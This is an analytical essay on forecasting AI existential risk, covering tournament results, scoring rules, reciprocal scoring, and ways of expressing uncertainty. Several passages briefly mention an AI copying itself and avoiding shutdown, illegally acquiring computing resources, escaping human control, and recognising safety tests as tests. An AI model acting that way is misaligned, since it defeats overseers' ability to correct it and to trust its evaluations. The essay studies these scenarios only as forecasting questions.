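By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

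| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each figure as one forecast, the superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

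Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts. But they all had the same cause: AI systems in general improved faster than expected. The four outcomes are therefore closer to a single surprise.

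The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their climate forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

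Neither group of individuals beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change, but not the trend.

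The Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about any of the long-run risks. Neither the sceptics nor the participants worried about extinction can therefore claim the better record. The test could also have missed a real connection, because it had only 38 questions and many of them were easy for anyone who predicted that things would continue as before. A better test will come in 2030, when many more questions have answers. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% probability and the experts 9%.

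### Forecasts by the 2026 expert panel

The Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Many of the questions have answers within about a year, so the panel's forecasts can be checked sooner than the tournament's.

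So far the panel has repeated the tournament's main mistake. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so the leap was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.)

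The panel forecast a different measure in April and May 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

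These misses are all in the same direction, and the panelists have begun to adjust. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale of technological importance, about twice as much as the experts did, and the two groups now give similar answers. Coherent forecasters who could predict which way their estimates would move would already have moved them. Several misses in the same direction therefore suggest that the panel should expect faster progress than it does now.

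The implications of the misses for catastrophe forecasts are much less clear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Someone who underestimated AI's progress should probably raise such figures somewhat, since capable systems arrive sooner. But most disagreement about catastrophe concerns what those systems would do and how people would respond, and a programming test provides little information about either.

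The panel also forecasts its own members' later opinions. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median date if they do. Such questions will have answers, but they are easy to misread, because a forecast that 20% of panelists will say something has happened is not the same as a 20% chance that it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed a question about what panelists would say, and the Institute corrected it after a reader noticed the error.

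### Could a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject the use of these probabilities in policy, argue that no realistic number of scored forecasts could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. They imagine a forecaster F, who always gives an event's true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. G would exaggerate a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. Assuming that the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they conclude that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

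The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage per event is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Meanwhile luck makes individual scores vary a great deal, with a variance of roughly 0.1. The luck in an average of N scores shrinks only with the square root of N, so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ before the advantage stands out. (This leaves out the constants. With them, the figures are about two billion and two trillion.)

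But Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck in the comparison comes from one of them happening to get events with more surprising outcomes. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them and that luck cancels out. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For an event with a true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage under the Brier score is (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, this comes to ∆ = ε³/3. Under the logarithmic score the average is about ∆ = ε²/4.
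2. The difference between their scores varies mainly because some of these unlikely events happen, and then G's higher number earns the better score. The variance per event, V, is about ε⁴/3 under the Brier score and ε²/4 under the logarithmic score.
3. After N events, F's expected lead is N∆, with a standard deviation of √(NV). If the lead roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), F has a 95% chance of being ahead when N∆ = 1.645 × √(NV), so N = 1.645² × V/∆².
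4. This gives 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000 events, for the Brier score, and 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000, for the logarithmic score.

The normal approximation is rough here because we would expect only four or five of the events on which F and G differ to happen. Allowing for this raises both figures by about a quarter. Either way, scoring both people on the same events reduces the number required from billions or trillions to roughly 100,000.

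An organiser could tell F and G apart with even fewer questions by asking only about events with probabilities below 1%. F and G agree on 99% of those 100,000 questions, so something like 1,000 would be enough. If G gave 1% to events whose real probability was one in a million, about 300 would be enough, by the rule of three. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for ordinary rare events, such as a particular company going bankrupt within a month.

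Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a track record, because nobody can assemble 1,000 independent chances of extinction, or even 300, and see how many come true. A forecaster who predicts rare bankruptcies accurately could still exaggerate the dangers of AI, because she may have a theory about AI that biases her forecasts and no such theory about bankruptcies. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design for tournaments like the one held in 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. This could teach them to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, but it wouldn't show which probability applies to AI.

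Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score pushes forecasters towards high estimates. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range because the score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, but the penalty doesn't justify that choice. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, as they partly concede in a footnote. The average should also be her actual credence, for the same reason that a person who doesn't know which of 64 combinations is real should average over them.

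### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Some forecasts can never be scored against an outcome. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes instead dividing good forecasters into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay within days, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

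This method rewards agreement, so forecasters need some reason to agree on the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and that they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, no one gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, their best plan is to work hard too.

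In a more general version, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. Let α be the weight she gives to being close to the truth and π the weight she gives to being close to the others. Her best forecast is then:

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × the average she expects from the others) ÷ (α + π)

If everyone has only their own unbiased evidence, her best estimate of the others' average is her estimate of the truth. The two terms are then equal, so she reports what she believes.

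Karger and colleagues tested this with 1,284 people online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for the best Brier scores, another group prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group prizes drawn by lot. The researchers measured each person's errors relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers mean greater accuracy. The median was −0.53 for the group competing on the outcomes, −0.52 for the group predicting the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. Predicting other forecasters thus produced the same improvement as predicting the world. (The 17 superforecasters themselves scored −0.87.)

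On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group competing on the outcomes did slightly but significantly better, at −0.61 against −0.51. But that measure isn't a good test, because it adds up the squared distance between the outcome and each of five points in a person's range. A person could therefore improve her expected score by giving the same number for all five points, even if she was unsure.

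Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Effort helps with oil prices, because anyone can improve a forecast by looking up recent prices. It may not help much with extinction, for which there is so little evidence. Forecasters also now have an easier way to guess, because the medians from 2022 are public. Suppose a forecaster comes to believe that the risk is 5%, but expects everyone else to stay near the published 0.38%. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best forecast is (5% + 3 × 0.38%) ÷ 4, or about 1.5%. If others reason in the same way, forecasts in the next tournament could show a reassuring convergence only because everyone expected the others to stay near the 2022 medians.

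The designers anticipated most of this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* says that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee truth, since it "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that the logic fails if people can take lazy shortcuts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose anonymous teams to make collusion harder, and large teams to deal with private information that a forecaster expects others to lack. If each member of a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But neither remedy helps when everyone has read the same published median.

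The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts in 2022 gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is at most weak evidence for the lower probabilities. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views are close to typical will predict the others well, whether or not those views are right.

### Questions that should change people's minds

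Another way to check beliefs about 2100 is to ask what would change them by 2030. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. To be coherent, a person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to her current estimate. Suppose someone gives an existential catastrophe a probability of 25% and thinks a certain piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If the news would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

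For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI, all experts on the subject, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They were looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

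The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the remaining gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

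An invented example shows how a question that matters to both sides can do so little to narrow the gap between them. Suppose the worried person gives such a finding a 50% chance, and would move from 20% to 22% if it comes and to 18% if it doesn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 0.75% if it comes and to 0.05% if it doesn't. If it comes, the sceptic's estimate rises to six times its earlier level, but the gap widens from 19.9 to 21.3 points. If it doesn't come, the gap narrows to about 18. If the chance of the finding is 30%, halfway between the chances the two people give it, the expected gap is 18.9 points, about 5% smaller than at the start.

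Much of the disagreement concerns events too far away for such a test. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

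By 2030, researchers will be able to score the two groups' forecasts of the cruxes, and the group that does better will deserve more trust about AI in the near term. The conditional forecasts are harder to check. If a forecaster says that the METR finding would raise her estimate to 22%, and METR reports that finding, researchers can check whether she raises her estimate as she said, but not whether 22% is the right figure.

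A conditional forecast also doesn't measure a policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments were most likely to impose them where many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives. Similarly, someone might expect more danger from AI in a world with strict regulation, because governments would probably regulate strictly only after a frightening accident. To avoid this confusion, organisers can ask what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. But the government usually won't adopt it, so there is no outcome to score the forecasts against, and the organisers have to fall back on reciprocal scoring.

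AI systems may eventually do much of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, although about a year earlier the Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The Institute has since launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) notes that, without tiring, AI models can answer many more questions than people can. An AI forecaster could build the record of 100,000 forecasts that no person ever will, if someone could supply the questions. But those forecasts would be about events like bankruptcies and elections, and whether accuracy on them carries over to extinction would be as uncertain for the AI as it is for the superforecasters.

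## Does a single number show how much is known?

Suppose we have two coins. We know that one is fair, and we know nothing about the bias of the other. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 50% for both, but for the second coin this is only because we have no reason to favour heads over tails.

Each coin then lands heads three times in a row. The fair coin stays at 50%, because any fair coin does this one time in eight. For the unknown coin, a uniform prior and Bayes' rule give:

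probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

The result is 4/5, or 80%. Nobody who had heard only "50%" for each coin could have told which of them would move.

The coins differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the weight of an argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but on his account it always adds weight. He also warned that we can compare weights only in some cases. A thousand tosses carry more weight than the first three of them, but it isn't clear how to compare a thousand tests of a chatbot with an argument from extinct species. Low weight is also different from low probability. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote in *The General Theory*, Keynes's later book on economics, where he explains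 that by "very uncertain" he doesn't mean "very improbable".

A probability with a lot of evidence behind it usually resists change. If we toss the unknown coin 998 times and get 499 heads, the probability of heads is 50% again, but three more heads now raise it only to 50.15%. Resistance doesn't prove that there is evidence, though, because a stubborn person who has decided for no reason that the coin is fair will also stay at 50%. More evidence can also make a probability easier to change. A developer who has seen 1,000 clean test runs may then learn that the model recognised most of them as tests. She would have more relevant evidence but less reason to stand by her estimate.

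### A distribution over possible rates

We can report the difference by giving a probability for each possible bias of the coin. After three heads, the average bias is 80%, but there is still a 6% chance that the coin favours tails. We need the whole distribution to work out how much the next toss should change our estimate.

Extinction through AI has no underlying rate comparable to a coin's bias, so *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* suggests spreading credence over several models of the world. Harriet, an invented example, gives 5% to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which its chance is 1%, and 25% to one in which its chance is one in a trillion. Her overall credence is 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the first model. If she reads that the world's defences against biological weapons are weak, she can raise the 1% and leave the other two models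 alone, which she couldn't do if she remembered only the 5.7%.

The same essay describes how this can go wrong. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that someone will switch off. He says he doesn't know. When she insists on numbers, he says the chance is at least 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and assigns a 1% probability to each order of magnitude from there up to certainty. The average of this distribution is 1 in 230, which becomes a headline. About 90% of that average comes from the 1% he assigned to the highest band, between 10% and 100%.

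A reader of the essay replied that the prior was wrong, not the averaging. If the cosmologist had started from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an equally arbitrary choice, the average would have been 1 in 2,300. The reader seems right. Someone who really held the cosmologist's distribution should have a credence of 1 in 230, but someone who knows nothing has no reason to hold that distribution, because it contains more information than a single number.

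### A range of probabilities

Another way is to try many priors and report the lowest and highest answers. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails. If each imaginary toss can instead be heads or tails, the probability of heads ranges from heads ÷ (tosses + 2) to (heads + 2) ÷ (tosses + 2).

| Evidence about the coin | Uniform prior | Range |
|---|---|---|
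| No tosses | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 80% | 60% to 100% |
| 499 heads in 998 tosses | 50% | 49.9% to 50.1% |

The philosopher Karl Popper used a case like this to argue against the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. If the probability is 50% both before and after a long series of tosses, we appear to have learned nothing from them. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, answers that the weight has grown. He takes his measure of weight from the philosopher Henry Kyburg: the narrower the range of probabilities, the greater the weight.

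The width of the range still depends on how many imaginary tosses are chosen. With 20 instead of two, three heads would give a range from 13% to 100%. A range can also fail to settle a decision. If a ticket that pays $100 on heads costs $70, a person who puts the chance of heads at 80% should buy it, but a person whose range is 60% to 100% gets no clear answer.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some analysts report two numbers for a claim, one for its support and one for its possibility. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this for AI catastrophes. He draws on a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

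In his example, we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. How confident can we be that the next roll will show a star?

- **Belief** is 1/6, because we know of one side with a star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have no star.
- **Probability** is 1/3, if we assume that the unseen sides are like the ones we have seen.

For a catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's judgement into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. Then:

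Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts can arrive at the same probability with very different amounts of ignorance:

| C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row thinks she knows everything relevant, while the one in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way. Lohn adds that even worried and sceptical forecasters whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could in principle have the same Belief and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. He doubts they do in practice, because the worried forecasters also gave arguments for expecting catastrophe, such as that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct.

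The two rows share a probability only because the formula leaves out I. If the expert in the bottom row split her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be 49.9%. Using the formula means assuming that what she doesn't know resembles the little she does know. That assumption is reasonable for the sides of a die, but AI may be most dangerous in the very ways nobody has yet been able to study.

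### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and both are certain about the rest, so that neither admits any ignorance. If their evidence is independent, Lohn combines their judgements by multiplying them:

| Expert A | Expert B | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.68 |
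| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.12 |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 |

The experts contradict each other in the last two rows, which add up to a conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the remaining 0.71 up to 1, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule, named after the computer scientist Ronald Yager, counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule makes sense if the contradictory combinations are impossible, and Yager's rule makes sense if the conflict is a sign that the experts don't understand the problem well.

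Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats each expert as having independent evidence that lowered the probability from 50%. If both had instead started at 1%, their evidence would have raised it a great deal, and Bayes' rule would combine the two estimates into 81%. If they had merely read the same articles, either calculation would wrongly count the same evidence twice. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives about 17% here.

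The result also depends on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant that they didn't know, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made one kind famous. One expert is 99% certain that the cause of a disaster will be a cyberattack, another is 99% certain that it will be a war, and each gives the remaining 1% to a pandemic. By Dempster's rule, a pandemic is then certain, because it is the only cause that both experts consider possible. Lohn also warns policymakers to be as sceptical of expert opinions on the strength of evidence as of expert probabilities. Experts may be even worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility, because they have had less practice. He mainly recommends that policymakers ask for the strength of the evidence for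 and against the catastrophe, as well as its probability.

### Proof and truth

Decades earlier, the computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argued that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part needs to know the probability that it is faulty rather than the probability that she can prove it is.

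One of Lohn's own examples shows the difference. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives 80% Belief in his guilt, and Lohn says the probability must be higher, since Mustard could be guilty even if she is unreliable. But if there are six equally likely suspects, and an unreliable Mrs Peacock would accuse Mustard whatever had happened because she hates him, the probability of his guilt is only 50% by Bayes' rule. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) explains that the method ignores evidence for which nobody has specified a probability. Here, the missing probability is how likely an unreliable witness was to accuse Mustard anyway.

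Pearl also shows that the gap between Belief and Plausibility can be zero even when something relevant is unknown. A court will find one of three prisoners guilty, each with a probability of 1/3. The jailer, who knows the verdict, tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first prisoner is the guilty one, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 50%, so the gap doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The rule would give the same result if the jailer named the third prisoner, so the first prisoner could raise his Belief in his own guilt from 33% to 50% without hearing the answer.

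Pearl concludes that the gap measures neither ignorance nor conflict. Lohn quotes his praise of the theory as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl goes on to say that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness. In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (1992), Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat defend the theory by treating Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range of possible probabilities. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* reports that most of those who responded to him reject that interpretation. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts that Pearl's argument is correct under its assumptions but questions whether they always apply.

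These objections are strongest against the rules for combining experts' judgments. They do little to weaken the case for asking Lohn's two extra questions, because a policymaker can ask both and still base her decision on an ordinary probability.

### Acting now or gathering evidence first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doesn't think a probability needs to show how much evidence is behind it. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he compares a fair coin, a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Heads gets 50% in each case, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes. He argues that we also leave out the evidence in ordinary language, and that anyone who wants to know about it can ask. We answer "no" when someone asks whether vaccines cause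 autism, and we give the same answer about drinking monkey blood, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second.

Alexander also defends putting numbers on events that happen only once. An expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely" might mean 5%, or that it is about as likely as a trip to another galaxy, and space agencies would plan differently for 5% and 25%. An oil trader who relies on numbers from Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, will do better over many questions than one who picks numbers at random. So if Samotsvety gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance, Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance. This argument is convincing for politics, where Samotsvety has a record. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a number is still the best way to express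 a lightly held opinion.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A safeguard that would prevent the accident costs $120 million. Without it, the expected loss is $100 million, so a company that wants to minimise expected costs and must decide today should not buy it. As Alexander says, the amount of evidence behind the 10% makes no difference to this decision.

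It does matter if the company can run a test first. If the 10% comes from long experience with nearly identical systems, a test will hardly change it and is worth almost nothing. But the 10% could also be an average. For example, there might be a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that makes an accident 46% likely, and an 80% chance of no flaw, in which case an accident is 1% likely. If a test would reveal the flaw, the company could buy the safeguard only if the flaw was there. The expected cost would be 0.2 × $120 million + 0.8 × $10 million, or $32 million, so the test is worth up to $68 million.

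The value of the test also depends on the price of the safeguard. At $5 million, the company should buy the safeguard with or without the flaw, since even a 1% chance of an accident costs $10 million on average. The test is then worthless because its result wouldn't change the decision. Pearl states the general principle that someone who would choose the same action whatever an experiment showed should choose it without running the experiment. Ignorance alone is therefore not a reason to wait, since there may be no useful test, or the accident may happen before the test is done.

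So Alexander is right that a probability doesn't have to show how much information is behind it, as long as someone explains this when a decision depends on it. The most useful question to ask an expert is how far a particular test could move her estimate. Neither the 10% nor a general statement about the strength of her evidence would show that.

### Can evidence bring the estimates together?

More evidence helps settle a dispute only if the two sides agree on how to interpret it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that even perfect reasoners might never agree on the probability of some catastrophes. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches give roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because everyone accepts the same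 laws of motion and every observation of the asteroid's path narrows the estimate.

People who disagree about AI don't share a theory in this way. Some expect advanced AI to escape human control, while others expect institutions to adapt in time. If both theories predict events so far equally well, those events don't change the odds between them under Bayes' rule. New evidence can also widen the disagreement. If a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than the safeguards and raise her estimate of doom. Another may expect the news to alarm governments into regulating AI, and lower his.

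The essay argues that averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, may not steady the estimate, because the weights in the average depend on the concepts a person starts with. It uses a mathematical way of setting priors in which a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit (a 0 or 1) needed to write it as a computer program. The program's length depends on the programming language, and the essay compares each side's basic concepts to such a language.

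Suppose the alarming theories imply an 80% chance of doom and the reassuring ones 2%. If a person's concepts make the alarming theories five bits shorter, those theories start with odds of 32 to 1, and she estimates a 78% chance of doom. An opponent whose concepts make the reassuring theories five bits shorter estimates about 4%. The gap has a limit, because the length of the program needed to translate one person's language into the other's caps the difference in their priors.

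The essay also objects to broad definitions of doom, such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can ever confirm that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover the following year. Any procedure that classifies futures after a limited time will therefore get some of them wrong. This problem doesn't affect claims with a deadline, such as extinction by 2100.

Astronomers on a planet that no meteor had ever hit could still work out what an approaching one would do, so the lack of a precedent is not itself the difficulty. The essay accepts this, and its argument depends on the stronger assumption that rival theories of AI fit the evidence equally well. It claims that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't remove the influence of the priors, but that is wrong for many theories. If a theory puts the danger at 1% a year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in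 23,000, so such a period would count overwhelmingly against it. Only theories in which the danger always lies further ahead would be unaffected.

Evidence can also arrive much sooner. The two people who disagree about the security flaws presumably also disagree about whether governments will respond to them, and they can check that within a year or two. Each might then revise their view of governments but keep the same estimate of doom. Something like this may have happened already, since accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with views about long-run risks. But that would show only that people connect their short-range and long-range views loosely, and the evidence could still bear on doom.

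The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on early warning signs and on which way each sign should move their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human help. This is sensible, but progress may be slow, because even the best questions that the worried and sceptical forecasters found in 2023 did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

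People can sometimes make a decision without agreeing on a number. In a paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through probabilities of doom from 1% to 99% instead of choosing one. If a policy is best at every value in that range, people who disagree about the probability can still adopt it. If it is best only above 10%, they just need to agree on whether the probability is above 10%, which is easier than agreeing on its exact value.

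## What goes wrong when a stated probability is treated as certain?

People can misuse a probability they agree on if they forget what it depends on. An engineer may calculate that the chance of an accident is one in a billion, but the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is almost certainly higher than that.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. The probability that a reader wants is:

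P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. She thinks a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives that one in a thousand too. The formula becomes:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001

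This is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument. The same applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because that makes only the first term zero.

Ord and colleagues use journals' retraction rates to judge whether one in a thousand is a reasonable chance of a flaw. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but the estimate from a statistical model was between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so one in a thousand may well be too low, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

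It is much harder to estimate how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. The table varies this estimate and keeps the other two numbers from the example.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

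The number in the left column is roughly what the reader would have believed without seeing the report. Ord and colleagues accept that we usually have very little idea what it should be. Their formula gives a strong reason not to take one in a billion at face value, but the one in a million is only as reliable as the guess used to calculate it.

The formula can change estimates of AI risk a great deal, raising very low ones and lowering very high ones. Greg Colbourn's opponent in the bet on AI doom put the risk of extinction at about one in a million over a decade. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction within the decade if it is, the risk rises to about one in 10,000. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrives. If there is a 20% chance that his argument is wrong, and a 20% chance of doom if it is, that estimate falls to 76%.

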